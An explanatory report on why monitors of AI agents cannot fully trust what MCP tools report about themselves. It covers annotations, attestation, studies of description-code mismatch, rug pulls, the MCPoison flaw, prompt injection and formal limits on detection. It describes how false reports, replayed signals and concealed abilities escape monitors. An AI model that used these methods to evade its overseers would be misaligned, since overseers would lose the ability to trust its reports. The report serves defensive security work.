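# When a Monitor Cannot Trust What a Tool Reports

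## What does a monitor rely on when a tool reports a result?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing and calling tools. A tool is a function or service that takes a request, returns a reply and may also change something in the world. For example, it might look up a record, scan a file, send a message or move money. Language models make mistakes, and outsiders can manipulate them, so an organisation that runs agents may add a monitor. The monitor is separate from both the agent and the tool, and it allows, blocks or flags tool calls and their results.

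A monitor can judge only the information it receives. If the organisation wrote the tool and runs it on its own machines, its engineers can read the code and watch the process. They can do neither with an upstream tool, which is one that a third party wrote or runs and whose workings are hidden. The monitor then has a description that the tool's author wrote in advance and the reply that the tool's code produced. Both are self-reports, meaning information that a tool provides about itself, its effects or its findings.

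### Paying an invoice

Suppose a company's accounts agent receives an email from a supplier with an invoice for €8,400 attached. The agent calls three tools, each from a different vendor. A directory tool looks up the supplier and returns a bank account number. A scanner examines the attachment and returns "clean". A payment tool takes the account number and the amount and returns "sent" and a reference.

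These replies are different kinds of claims. The account number is a claim about the world, that this account belongs to this supplier, and it was true or false before anyone asked. "Clean" is a security verdict, which even a good scanner sometimes gets wrong. "Sent" is a claim about an effect the tool itself was supposed to cause, and the company's bank statement will eventually show whether it did. Before any call, the monitor also has a claim about what each tool is (this vendor's scanner, say) and a claim about what it may do (the directory reads records and changes nothing).

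Any of the five can be false, with different consequences. If the account number is wrong, the money goes to a thief. A false "clean" result lets malware onto the accounts machine. A false "sent" leaves the supplier unpaid, and if the tool reports an error after a payment has gone through, the agent may retry and pay twice.

### Tool descriptions and the four annotations

Agents often connect to tools like these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools. Its specification divides the work between a host (the application that contains the language model), a client (a connector inside the host) and a server (the program that offers the tools). When it released a new version of the standard on 28 July, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software development kits. That gives some idea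 of scale, though downloads are a poor count of users.

The client requests a list of tools from the server, which returns a definition of each. According to the Model Context Protocol page on tools, a definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the inputs, and it may also include a display title, icons, a schema for the outputs and a set of annotations. The language model uses the description to choose a tool. A monitor relies on the same text, all of it written by the server's author, to determine what the tool does.

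Annotations are the part meant for software. Four of them are yes-or-no hints about behaviour, which the standard added in its March 2025 revision.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Assumed if absent | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing in its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something, where other tools only add | true | Show a warning before the call |
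| idempotentHint | A repeat call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, such as the web | true | Scrutinise the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are the worst case. A tool with no annotations counts as one that changes things, perhaps destructively, may repeat its effect if the agent calls it twice, and reaches outside the company. This is about right for a payment tool, which may pay twice if called twice. It is wrong for a directory tool, but the error causes only a few needless confirmations.

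Problems start when an annotation relaxes a default. According to the Model Context Protocol developer documentation, idempotentHint matters most for tools that modify their environment. Suppose a payment tool's developer sets it to true, honestly but wrongly believing that the server discards duplicate orders. If the network drops a reply, the client retries and pays the supplier twice, for a total of €16,800.

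The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for one of the official development kits, is stricter. It states that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers, and its warning that descriptions may be unfaithful covers even the display title.

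MCP's designers raised this problem when they reviewed the original proposal for annotations. According to a blog post by Model Context Protocol, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The reviewers compromised by making every annotation a hint that clients treat as untrusted by default, with each client deciding how much weight to give it based on what it knows about the server. The post warns that a server can set readOnlyHint to true and still delete the user's files, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should get it from network controls or a sandbox (an enclosure that restricts what a program can reach).

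Under this compromise, a client still has to decide which servers to trust. According to the post, most clients trust a server because the user installed it. Many servers also ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they honour the cautious defaults. Descriptions can be wrong because nobody updated them, and how often that happens is an empirical question. The protocol cannot help much with these problems because, according to its own specification, it cannot enforce its security principles.

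### One payment, from request to reply

Put the monitor in a gateway, a machine on the network path between the client and the payment server, and follow the payment call.

The language model produces a proposed call, which consists of the tool's name and the arguments, here an account number and €8,400. Nothing has happened yet. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime for agents built around this gap between proposal and execution, in which the model only proposes actions and the host application authorises them. This is a good point for a monitor to check the call, because it can see the complete arguments directly, without relying on a tool's report. However, the call doesn't establish that the account belongs to the supplier. The agent copied the account number from the directory's earlier reply.

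The monitor now has to decide. MCP recommends that clients show the inputs to the user and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. Confirmation may not help much here unless the user has the supplier's bank details from another source. Otherwise, she sees the same number from the directory that the monitor sees, and it looks fine.

If the monitor allows the call, the request goes out. Under the July revision, requests over the web carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a gateway can authorise a call without opening the body. A gateway that reads only these two fields can identify a call to the payment tool but not where the money is going. Server authors can also have selected arguments copied into the headers, though the specification advises against this for passwords, keys and personal data. A gateway that opens the body has a full record of what it forwarded,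 when, and to which address.

The monitor then cannot see what happens to the call, only that time is passing. The payment server may instruct a bank, put the order in a queue, pass it to a subcontractor or do nothing.

The reply contains text for the model and often structured data, such as a status and a reference number. If the server's author published an output schema, the client should check the reply against it. The check confirms that the status is a permitted value and that the reference number has the right format, but not that the status is true, so a false "sent" would pass. When a tool fails during execution, the server marks the result with an error flag, so a result without the flag is only the server's own report that the tool did not fail. The server may also ask for more input, such as the user's confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached.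 The monitor can see the question and the answer but not why the server asked.

Last, the reply enters the model's context and steers what comes next. The agent marks the invoice as paid and writes to the supplier.

The monitor therefore sees messages directly but learns about events only through what those messages report. In research on data provenance, the recording of what happened to data inside a computer system, Alam and Wang (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement*, separate records that a system captures itself, for instance in the core of the operating system, from "disclosed provenance", which applications report about their own work. In the design they describe, the recorder checks an application's integrity before accepting its disclosed records, using a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the application's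 program file. Everything a remote tool sends back is disclosed provenance, and the monitor has no program file to check.

### Authentic, accurate and honest

A reply is authentic if it comes from the named source unaltered, and accurate if it is true. A source is honest if it does not misstate what it did or found. Strictly speaking, only the people who write and run a tool can be honest, so calling a tool honest means only that its reply matches what the code did and found. The invoice shows that one of these properties can hold without another, though people often confuse them.

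Last week a fraudster telephoned the directory's vendor, posed as the supplier and had the bank details changed. The directory now gives the agent a false account number, even though its reply comes from the vendor's own server over an encrypted connection, arrives unaltered and accurately reports what the database holds.

To save on computing costs, the scanner's vendor has it skip large files and return "clean" for them. The supplier's invoice is a large file that happens to be harmless, so the verdict is accurate even though the tool is dishonest. A monitor that later received confirmation that the file was harmless would count the verdict as evidence for trusting the scanner.

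The payment tool sends the money, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. A badly configured cache on the network path then returns a "sent" reply saved from an earlier payment. That reply is accurate because the money was sent, but it isn't authentic because the payment tool didn't produce it in response to this call.

Authenticity is the easiest of these properties to check, because Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web connections, routinely provides most of it. It is also easy to infer too much from it. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), explains that a certificate ties a cryptographic key to a name, such as a web address, but does not show the state of the software behind that name. A server that an attacker has taken over can still present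 a valid certificate.

The company needs accurate results. Honesty matters to the monitor mostly as a guide to accuracy, especially that of the next reply. The scanner that skips large files was right to report "clean" today, but it will report the same for a large file that carries malware.

### When an honest tool relays hostile text

Suppose instead that the supplier's attachment contains an instruction, aimed at the language model, to do something the user never asked for. A document reader extracts the text faithfully, so its reply is authentic, honest and accurate as a transcript. But language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions that someone planted in a document, so the agent may act on the planted ones. This is called indirect prompt injection. The MCP post on annotations cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a calendar event with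 a malicious description, a calendar tool that only had to pass the description on, and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

Injection and false reporting are different problems because they need different remedies. The document reader would rightly pass a test of its honesty, and the injection would still get through. A filter that looks for planted instructions would find none in a false account number, which is only a string of digits. Jin and colleagues separate a related pair of threats. For an external document that carries instructions, they name the separation of data from authority as the concern. For tool poisoning, where the hidden instructions are in the tool's own description, they name the tool's provenance and the validation of its metadata. A malicious tool author can combine injection with false reporting by putting hostile text in the description and false values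 in the replies.

Of the four annotations, openWorldHint is the most relevant to injection, since it marks tools whose output may contain text from strangers. How much harm that text can do depends on what else the agent can reach. The software developer Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The invoice agent has all three, since it reads supplier records, opens attachments from outside and writes emails.

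### A perfect monitor with false inputs

Security theory's ideal monitor, the reference monitor, dates from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. It checks every attempt by a subject (a user or process) to use an object (such as a file or network connection) against a policy. According to Alam and Wang's summary, it must be tamperproof, mediate every access, and be small enough for someone to verify.

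We can build one for the invoice. The gateway runs on a machine that neither the agent nor any tool can write to, and a firewall drops any agent traffic that bypasses it. Its program is a page long, and someone has proved that it implements its policy, which is to allow a payment if the account number matches the one from the directory, the scanner returned "clean" and the amount equals the amount on the invoice. The gateway therefore meets all three requirements. The fraudster then makes his telephone call to the directory's vendor. No part of the gateway malfunctions, but the account number in the payment request matches the one in the directory's reply, so it lets €8,400 go to the thief.

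Alam and Wang give a similar example, though they use it to explain how investigators trace an attack. In Alice's smart home, the motion detector switches the house to "home" mode, which turns on the light. The light turning on then opens the window and starts the coffee machine. When an attacker outside the house fakes a motion event, every rule runs as it should and the window opens.

The classical requirements are not at fault here, because they concern the mechanism. In an operating system, the mechanism can base its decisions on facts the system maintains, such as which process made the request, which file it requested and what the permission table contains. A policy about invoices depends on facts from outside the system, such as who owns a bank account, and a proof about the gateway's code cannot establish those facts. Complete mediation also covers less than it seems to, because the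 gateway mediates the call to the payment server but nothing the server does afterwards.

### Attestation, and why it is often missing

One response is to require proof of what the tool's machine is running. Attestation is signed evidence of which code is running and in what environment, rooted in something the tool cannot alter. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which the IETF published as RFC 9334, provides the standard vocabulary. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises that evidence, typically against reference values, which are known-good measurements of the hardware and software. A relying party uses the verifier's result to decide how to treat the attester. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence. In the invoice example, the payment server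 would be the attester, the monitor would be the relying party, and the maker of the server's processor would be the endorser. The verifier could be a service that the company runs or hires.

Attestation differs from a self-report in who does the measuring, so the payment software would not write its own entry. In the RFC's example of a layered device, start-up code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the core of the operating system before starting it. Designers try to make the bottom layer impossible, or at least hard, for malicious code to change. The evidence would still only identify the code, which leaves open whether the code's answers are true. In the RFC, trust is a choice that one party makes about a system, while trustworthiness is a quality of that system. MCP's phrase "trusted server" blurs this distinction. Installing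 a server is a choice, and attestation would give some grounds for it.

For remote and commercial tools those grounds are often unavailable, and much of what is missing depends on the vendor. An ordinary computing environment may be unable to collect claims about itself, so the vendor has to run the service on hardware and software built to do so. The vendor also has to be willing to share the evidence, which can contain sensitive details of a system, and under the RFC an attester must trust whoever receives it. For a closed service that changes every week, probably only the vendor could supply the reference values, and a customer who cannot read the code would learn only that the vendor is running the software whose fingerprints it published. Someone with physical possession of a device can also attack it in ways that a remote party cannot, so a verifier might accept machines on its own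 premises and refuse machines that belong to others, including those that run remote tools.

The connecting standards are also unfinished. Mihalcea's draft, from July 2026, sets out goals for combining attestation with TLS but leaves the protocol design to later work. Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM each have their own evidence formats, so the two ends of a connection would first have to agree on one. The draft lists payment initiation among the operations before which a peer should present fresh evidence, so its goals cover the invoice case. However, MCP's standard tool definition has no dedicated field for such evidence. For systems that cannot attest, the RFC suggests reducing their access, taking them out of service or flagging them for repair. A company that depends on an outside payment service can realistically only reduce that service's access.

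## How do tools come to report falsely, and how often?

A company that cannot get attestation from its payment service has to judge the service's replies in some other way, and it helps to know what false reports look like and what causes them. Most of the cases here come from two studies of real MCP servers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared what developers wrote about their tools with what the code does. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, sorted 407 bug reports from projects that provide MCP servers.

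### Six forms of false report

- A wrong value: the directory returns the supplier's account number with two digits swapped.
- A true answer about the wrong entity: a server mixes up two users' sessions and answers one user with the other's project data. Taraghi and colleagues found two reports of leaks between sessions.
- An omission or empty reply: a developer describes a tool as searching local and cloud files, but the code searches only the local ones, so "no matches" is false for a file in the cloud.
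- Success claimed for work not done: a tool logs an operation as successful, but nothing has changed. Taraghi and colleagues found five reports of this kind.
- An undeclared side effect: a tool that its developer describes as saving code to a file also changes the file's permissions. Shi and colleagues found this one in a real server.
- A stale description: the payment tool's description still states that the server discards duplicate orders, although the developer removed that feature last month.

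An output schema, the published format for a tool's replies, would normally catch none of these. The swapped digits still form an account number, and an empty list is a valid list. The side effect may not appear in the reply.

### Defects, old documentation and overclaiming

An ordinary programming mistake can produce any of the six. To study faults in MCP servers, Taraghi and colleagues took 3,282 bug reports from 279 projects and labelled by hand the 407 that concerned MCP itself. Most of the labels describe trouble with installation, configuration or connections, which tends to produce an error. Few describe a tool that keeps running and reports something false. Besides the five false successes and two session leaks, there is one case of stale session state, in which a server keeps using old information after the user has switched to another project.

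These counts cover only reported bugs, and they probably understate the silent ones, because a user who believes a false "sent" message has no reason to file a report. The same study's survey of people who work on MCP servers is weak evidence of this. It drew 41 valid responses, and a fifth of those who answered the question had encountered session leaks, although only two of the 407 reports were about that fault. Such a small group of volunteers may have had more trouble than most, so the survey can't be used to estimate a rate either.

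Outdated or careless documentation is the next cause. Developers who use MCP's Python kit often don't write a separate description for the model, so the kit uses the explanatory note at the top of the function. A programmer may have written that note for other programmers and may not update it when the code changes. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, cites a measurement by Bharti, who followed 19,099 servers in the official registry for 89 days and found that the descriptions of only 8.6% changed in that time. This is weak evidence of how many descriptions are out of date, because an unchanged description is out of date only if the server itself changed. According to *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), inadequate descriptions can lead the model to choose the wrong tool, and everything it does after that is wasted.

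Developers also have a reason to overclaim, since a more impressive description can get a tool used more. In a test from *MCPXKIT* (2025), a security toolkit for MCP, describing a tool as the "best" option led the agent to choose it in more than 70% of trials. The test shows that overclaiming works, but not that developers overclaim for that reason. A developer may simply have described a feature she planned to add and never did.

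### Compromise, and approval that outlives the thing approved

Sometimes someone other than the developer is responsible for the falsehood. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) collected 67,057 servers from six public registries and looked for ways an outsider could take one over. On one registry, example configurations exposed server owners' access tokens. Other registries linked to accounts on hosting sites that the owners had deleted or renamed, which left the old names free for someone else to claim. Either weakness could let a stranger take control of a server that users already trust. A compromised software library can do the same to every tool that depends on it, without any change to the tool's own code. The fraudster who telephoned the directory's vendor also exploited a dependency, in that case on the vendor's customer records.

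The last cause is a deliberate change after approval, which the security literature calls a "rug pull". A developer publishes a tool that works as described, waits until people have adopted it, and then alters it. In 2025, for example, an update to the email tool postmark-mcp began copying users' outgoing mail to an outside address. Any change makes the earlier vetting less reliable, though a change alone doesn't prove bad intent. In an eleven-week census, 7 of 59 tools changed their replies.

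A flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor, shows how a client can miss such a change. Cursor reads its list of MCP servers from a configuration file, which a team can share through a code repository. For a server that runs on the user's machine, the entry includes the command that starts it. Check Point Research, which named the flaw "MCPoison", found that Cursor asked the user to approve an entry when it first appeared, but not when its command or arguments later changed. A colleague with permission to edit the shared file, or an intruder using that colleague's account, could therefore replace an approved command with a hostile one. Cursor would run the new command on the user's machine without warning, and again each time the user reopened the editor.

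The flaw is CVE-2025-54136 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), it affected Cursor up to version 1.2.4, and version 1.3 fixed it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) dates the record to 1 August 2025.

The user had approved one particular command, but Cursor attached her approval to the entry containing it, so the approval remained when the command changed. A monitor that checked the record would have correctly found that she had approved the entry. The obvious fix is to tie the approval to a hash of the entry's contents, so that any edit cancels it.

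That repair works less well for upstream tools. As Li and Gao explain, the entry for a remote server needs only a web address. The server's owner can replace all the code behind that address without changing the file, so the hash will still match. A client could also hash the tool's description, since hosts fetch descriptions again when they restart, but the code can change while the description stays the same.

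### Comparing descriptions with code

How common are tools whose descriptions don't match their code? Shi and colleagues give the most detailed answer so far. They treat a tool $T$ as a description (its name, input schema and text) together with the code that implements it. They write $\Phi$ for the tool's function and $\Psi$ for its effects on its surroundings, and define description-code inconsistency, or DCI, as follows:

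$$\text{DCI}(T) := (\Phi_{claim} \neq \Phi_{act}) \lor (\Psi_{act} \not\subseteq \Psi_{claim})$$

A tool is inconsistent if its claimed function differs from its actual function, or if it has effects its developer didn't declare. The functions must match exactly, so a description that claims too much is as inconsistent as one that discloses too little. Effects only have to stay within what the developer declared, so a description that warns of a file change the code never makes would pass the second test. That seems right for security, since the warning makes a client too careful rather than too trusting.

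The definition yields seven kinds of inconsistency, which the researchers illustrate with variations on a file-search tool.

| Kind | Description | What the code does | Caught, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file | 40 |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only | 40 |
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Searches cloud storage as well | 38 |
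| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name | 26 |
| Resource overuse | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first | 40 |
| Changed state | Search local files by name | Opens the folder's permissions to everyone | 39 |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Sends the query to an outside server | 40 |

The last column gives the results for the researchers' checker, DCIChecker, on artificial cases. The researchers started with 280 tools that had accurate descriptions. A language model suggested changes, and a person chose among them to make 40 inconsistent examples of each kind. DCIChecker caught nearly all of them except the ambiguous ones.

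DCIChecker analyzes source code without running the tool. For each tool in a server's code, it collects the function that implements the tool and the other project functions it calls, up to three layers deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and file deletions, with their arguments where it can determine them. It then gives the code, the list and the tool's description to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

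The model's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. On 400 real tools, it caught only 47.21% of the inconsistencies when asked whether description and code were consistent. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it caught all of them, but about a fifth of the inconsistencies it reported were not real. DCIChecker therefore uses both wordings. It accepts the two answers if they agree, including on the kind of inconsistency. If they differ, as they did for 153 of the 400 tools, it gives the model both lines of reasoning in a third prompt and asks it to decide between them.

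To test DCIChecker with all three steps, the researchers picked 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Two researchers judged every tool independently, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. They found that DCIChecker had wrongly flagged 8 tools and missed 5 inconsistent ones. Its accuracy on this sample was 96.75%. Precision, the share of flagged tools that were really inconsistent, was 96.00%, and recall, the share of inconsistent tools that it flagged, was 97.46%.

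The recall figure may be too high for the full set, because flagged tools made up half of this sample but only about a ninth of the tools the researchers audited. Of the 200 passed tools in the sample, five (2.5%) were inconsistent. If that rate held for all the roughly 15,100 tools that DCIChecker passed, it missed about 380. Its recall in the full set would then be nearer 83%, and the true share of inconsistent tools near 13%. Five misses are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that the published rate is, if anything, a little low.

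The published rate comes from 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers, all written in Python. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%) as inconsistent with their descriptions. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to check, the share was 11.20% of 17,030. At least one inconsistent tool appeared on 775 servers (35%), a higher share because each server offers several tools and one inconsistent tool is enough for the server to be counted. The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools accounted for 60% of all cases, and the same kind of inconsistency tended to recur within a server. The researchers suspect that shared habits and code templates are the cause.

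Mismatched functions made up 75.2% of the cases and undeclared side effects the other 24.8%. Overclaiming was the most common kind, at 35.40%. Each tool counts once, under its main fault, so some of the mismatched tools may also have undeclared side effects.

### Why 9.93% is not a rate of malice

Shi and colleagues counted inconsistencies regardless of the developer's intent, and they decline to accuse anyone, because the same code can result from malice or a mistake. One developer described a tool that submits orders to a trading exchange as requiring the user's explicit approval first, but the code submits the order immediately. The approval step may be a feature that nobody finished, or a false promise meant to attract users. Another tool, which its developer described as simply echoing a message, adds a secret key from the server's settings to every reply. That could be theft, or a line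 that someone added while debugging and forgot to remove.

Some cases also depend on how one reads the description. The study counts a tool with the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" as inconsistent because the code uploads the file to an outside service for conversion. A reader might reasonably take "local" to describe where the file is, not where the conversion happens. The user would still want to know about the upload, but the description would be hard to call a lie.

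A malicious tool can also be consistent with its description. The code of a poisoned tool may do exactly what its description states, apart from the instructions hidden in that description. And since DCIChecker follows function calls only within a project's own code, it could miss a harmful change inside an outside library. So the share of tools that are malicious could be higher or lower than the 9.93% figure.

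The study compares tools' descriptions with their code, not their replies with the facts, so its figure is also not a rate of false replies. The directory that gave out the fraudster's account number would have passed, since it looked up the supplier just as its developer described. A search tool whose description wrongly includes files in the cloud would fail, but it may answer correctly for months if nobody asks about one of those files.

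### What a random draw changes

All such figures depend on which servers the researchers examined. To test how much, Afsar took a random sample. A complete sweep of the official MCP registry on 22 August 2026 found 24,135 servers, of which 7,258 were active, ran on the user's own machine and came through npm, a large public library of JavaScript packages. He drew 400 of these at random, tried to start each one once without supplying passwords or making repairs, and recorded what happened.

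Of the 400 servers, 195 (48.8%) started and completed the opening exchange with Afsar's test program. Another 53 needed credentials, 2 were no longer available, and 150 failed to start. The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had none of MCP's four annotations. Afsar had earlier run the same test on 24 reference and popular servers that he chose by hand. Of those, 16 started, and 41.5% of their tools lacked annotations.

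The 17.3-point gap comes mostly from how the servers were selected. People who maintain reference servers tend to annotate their tools, and a hand-picked list is full of reference servers. The same preference raised the startup rate to 66.7%. A sample of only well-known servers will therefore make the ecosystem look better maintained than a random sample would. Still, a company that installs only popular servers may see a rate closer to 41.5% than to the random sample's figure, and neither figure accounts for how often agents call each tool.

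The figure from the random draw is also less precise than one based on 2,766 separate decisions would be. Every server in the draw that offered tools annotated either all of them (72 servers) or none (122 servers), so the sample contains only 194 decisions. One server offered 300 tools, so its developer's choice alone could move the result by nearly 11 percentage points.

A more serious limit for upstream tools is that the sample left out servers available only remotely, which Afsar's test could not reach. These made up 49.7% of the registry in August, up from 42.6% in July. Shi and colleagues faced a similar limit because they needed source code. Both studies therefore provide the least evidence about tools whose code a monitor can't inspect.

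A missing annotation is not a false report, because MCP's cautious defaults then apply. Afsar counted annotations but did not test whether they were true. He also found that none of the 2,766 tools had a seriously malformed schema, so developers can get the format right even when they omit the safety hints.

### Deliberate falsehood remains unmeasured

None of the studies cited here measures how often people deliberately build or alter tools to report falsely. Li and Gao come closest. They scanned servers from four of their registries before installation and found 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions, compared with 833 with exploitable flaws in their code. But "suspicious or vulnerable" is a judgment about text, and a scan of descriptions would not detect a payment tool that keeps the money and returns "sent" if its description was plain and looked accurate.

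Measuring how often tools are deliberately made to report falsely would require evidence of intent, which code rarely contains. It would also require monitoring remote servers over time, because a developer who plans to turn a tool against its users has a strong reason to make it report accurately while anyone is checking. Nobody yet knows what share of false "sent" replies are deliberate and what share are bugs.

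## What does a false report do to a monitor's decision?

The monitor receives the same false "sent" whether a bug or a theft caused it, and it has to decide whether the agent may mark the invoice as paid.

### Two situations, one reply

One afternoon, the company's payment tool sends €8,400 to the supplier and returns "sent" with a reference number. On another afternoon, it sends nothing but still returns "sent" with an equally plausible reference number. The gateway forwards the same request both times, waits about as long, and receives a reply that fits the schema. Any rule it applies to those records gives the same answer both times, so it either accepts the false report or flags the true one.

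*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves the general version in one line. Let $P(s)$ be everything an observer perceives in situation $s$, and let $g$ be the rule that turns those perceptions into a decision. If $P(s) = P(s')$, then $g(P(s)) = g(P(s'))$. The paper is about evaluating AI models, but the proof uses nothing specific to them, and Mahran lists a monitor's flag as one of the cases it covers. Putting a better language model inside the monitor only changes $g$, so the monitor would still make the same decision in both situations.

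Flagging replies at random doesn't help either. A monitor that flags 30% of "sent" replies catches 30% of the false ones and wrongly flags 30% of the true ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) gives a bound that also covers situations that look similar but not identical:

$$\text{BA} \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}$$

BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations the monitor flags and the share of compliant runs it passes. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of observations differs between violating and compliant runs, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The best possible balanced accuracy is 50% when TV is 0, the same as a coin toss, and 60% when TV is 0.2.

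Many false reports don't resemble true ones this closely. A payment tool that invents reference numbers may get the format wrong, and a scanner that skips large files may reply suspiciously fast. But a dishonest vendor can copy the format and add a delay. A bug can also make a false report look the same as a true one, because the same line of code can produce "sent" whether or not the money moved.

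### An observation the tool does not control

To detect a false report, a monitor needs at least one observation that differs between the safe and the unsafe situation and that the tool does not control. The company's bank statement meets both conditions. A second message from the payment tool, confirming the first, does not help because the tool controls it. The gateway's log of the outgoing request is outside the tool's control, but it does not help either because it looks the same on both afternoons.

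Mahran states this condition precisely for an evaluator that reads several channels. Suppose the observed party can make one channel show anything, the other channels show true readings, and the evaluator accepts a set of readings only if a single situation could have produced all of them. The observed party can then pass off one situation as another only if every channel outside its control gives the same reading in both. In the invoice case, the payment tool controls its reply but not the bank statement, which shows a payment on one afternoon and none on the other. The company will catch the false "sent" only if it compares the statement with the tool's replies.

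Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is a documented case outside AI. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes attack code that took over industrial controllers and cut the legitimate control program off from the real sensor signals. The code recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the control-room screens showed normal readings and the alarm software received no abnormal values. The replay could not hide broken centrifuges, but the plant's centrifuges failed so often that a breakage was weak evidence of sabotage. How much damage the attack did remains unclear, partly because no information is available on how many controllers it infected.

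### Scanning the same file three times

Most tools are neither certainly honest nor certainly corrupt, so a monitor has to work with probabilities. Suppose an honest scanner misses 5% of malicious files, and there is a 2% chance that the company's scanner is corrupt and returns "clean" for everything. (Both figures are invented for the example.) The chance that a malicious file gets through is

$$0.98 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 1 = 0.069$$

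or 6.9%. An obvious response is to scan each file several times and block it if any scan finds something. If an honest scanner's mistakes are independent from one scan to the next, $n$ scans give a miss rate of $0.98 \times 0.05^n + 0.02$.

| Scans per file | Miss rate of an honest scanner | Overall miss rate | Chance that the scanner is corrupt, if it missed a malicious file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% | 29% |
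| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.01% | 99.4% |

Scanning a malicious file three times instead of once makes an honest scanner 400 times less likely to miss it. The overall miss rate falls only to about 2.01%, and more scans cannot bring it below 2%, because repeating a scan does not correct a dishonest scanner's false reports.

The average also doesn't show how the misses would be distributed. If the company receives 1,000 malicious files in a year and scans each one three times, the expected number of misses is about 20, but the actual number is very unlikely to be 20. An honest scanner will probably miss none of the files, and a corrupt one will miss all 1,000.

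A "clean" verdict is still useful. If 1% of attachments are malicious and the scanner never raises a false alarm, one "clean" verdict reduces the chance that a file is malicious from 1% to about 0.07%. More scans can reduce it to about 0.02% but no further. That may be good enough for an ordinary accounts machine but not for one that can release large payments.

Even these figures overstate how much repeated scans help, because scans by the same software are rarely independent. A scanner that doesn't recognise a new piece of malware will usually miss it again a minute later, and the miss rate then stays close to 6.9%. According to another of Mahran's criteria, adding an observer to a group helps only if the new observer can tell apart two situations that the group could not.

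If the monitor instead looked for contradictions between the scans, it would suspect the honest scanner. With independent errors, an honest scanner contradicts itself on about 14% of malicious files over three scans, while a corrupt one always returns "clean". Mahran finds a similar reversal in tests for whether an AI model is hiding an ability. Under exhaustive testing, a detector that treats every failure as concealment flags all the models that are honestly weaker than the evaluator, but none of the stronger models that hide their extra ability by perfectly imitating a model as capable as the evaluator.

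### Guarantees that assume honest tools

Formal proofs about a monitor have the same dependence, usually as an assumption. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor whose central part is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The application's developers declare what each tool does and what the task permits, and the monitor checks every call before the tool runs. In the main example, an agent is allowed to send Alice the public fields of a private report, but only once. Her address must come from a designated directory lookup, and the report must go through a tool that keeps only the approved fields.

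The guarantees assume that tools perform only their declared effects. Shivakumar and colleagues list the behaviour of external tools among the things they trust. They point out that a compromised directory can return the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its rule, as happened when the proven gateway paid the thief.

The monitor stores the address from the first successful directory lookup, and if a later lookup in the same task returns a different one, it blocks sending to Alice for the rest of the task. This check doesn't catch a fraudster's address that the directory returns every time. The monitor can also mislabel the report. It labels the filtering tool's output as public because the developers declared that the tool selects only approved fields. If the tool lets a confidential field through, the label is wrong, and later checks rely on it.

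The limit of one send is less vulnerable to false reports. The monitor uses up the permission before the mail tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool reports a failure. The same rule would stop the agent from retrying the invoice payment after a false error. The monitor can enforce the limit because it counts attempts, which it observes directly. However, a genuine failure also uses up the permission, so the supplier stays unpaid until someone grants another. The limit also doesn't prevent the payment tool from paying twice on one order.

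*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) writes the underlying assumption as a formula:

$$\mathsf{Eff}(S_t, a) \subseteq \mathsf{Req}(a)$$

Here $\mathsf{Req}(a)$ is the set of protected effects that the monitor verified when it checked action $a$, and $\mathsf{Eff}(S_t, a)$ is the set of protected effects that $a$ has when it runs in state $S_t$. The monitor observes only part of that state, which is enough as long as the real effects stay within the verified ones, but a changed tool may do more than its call indicates.

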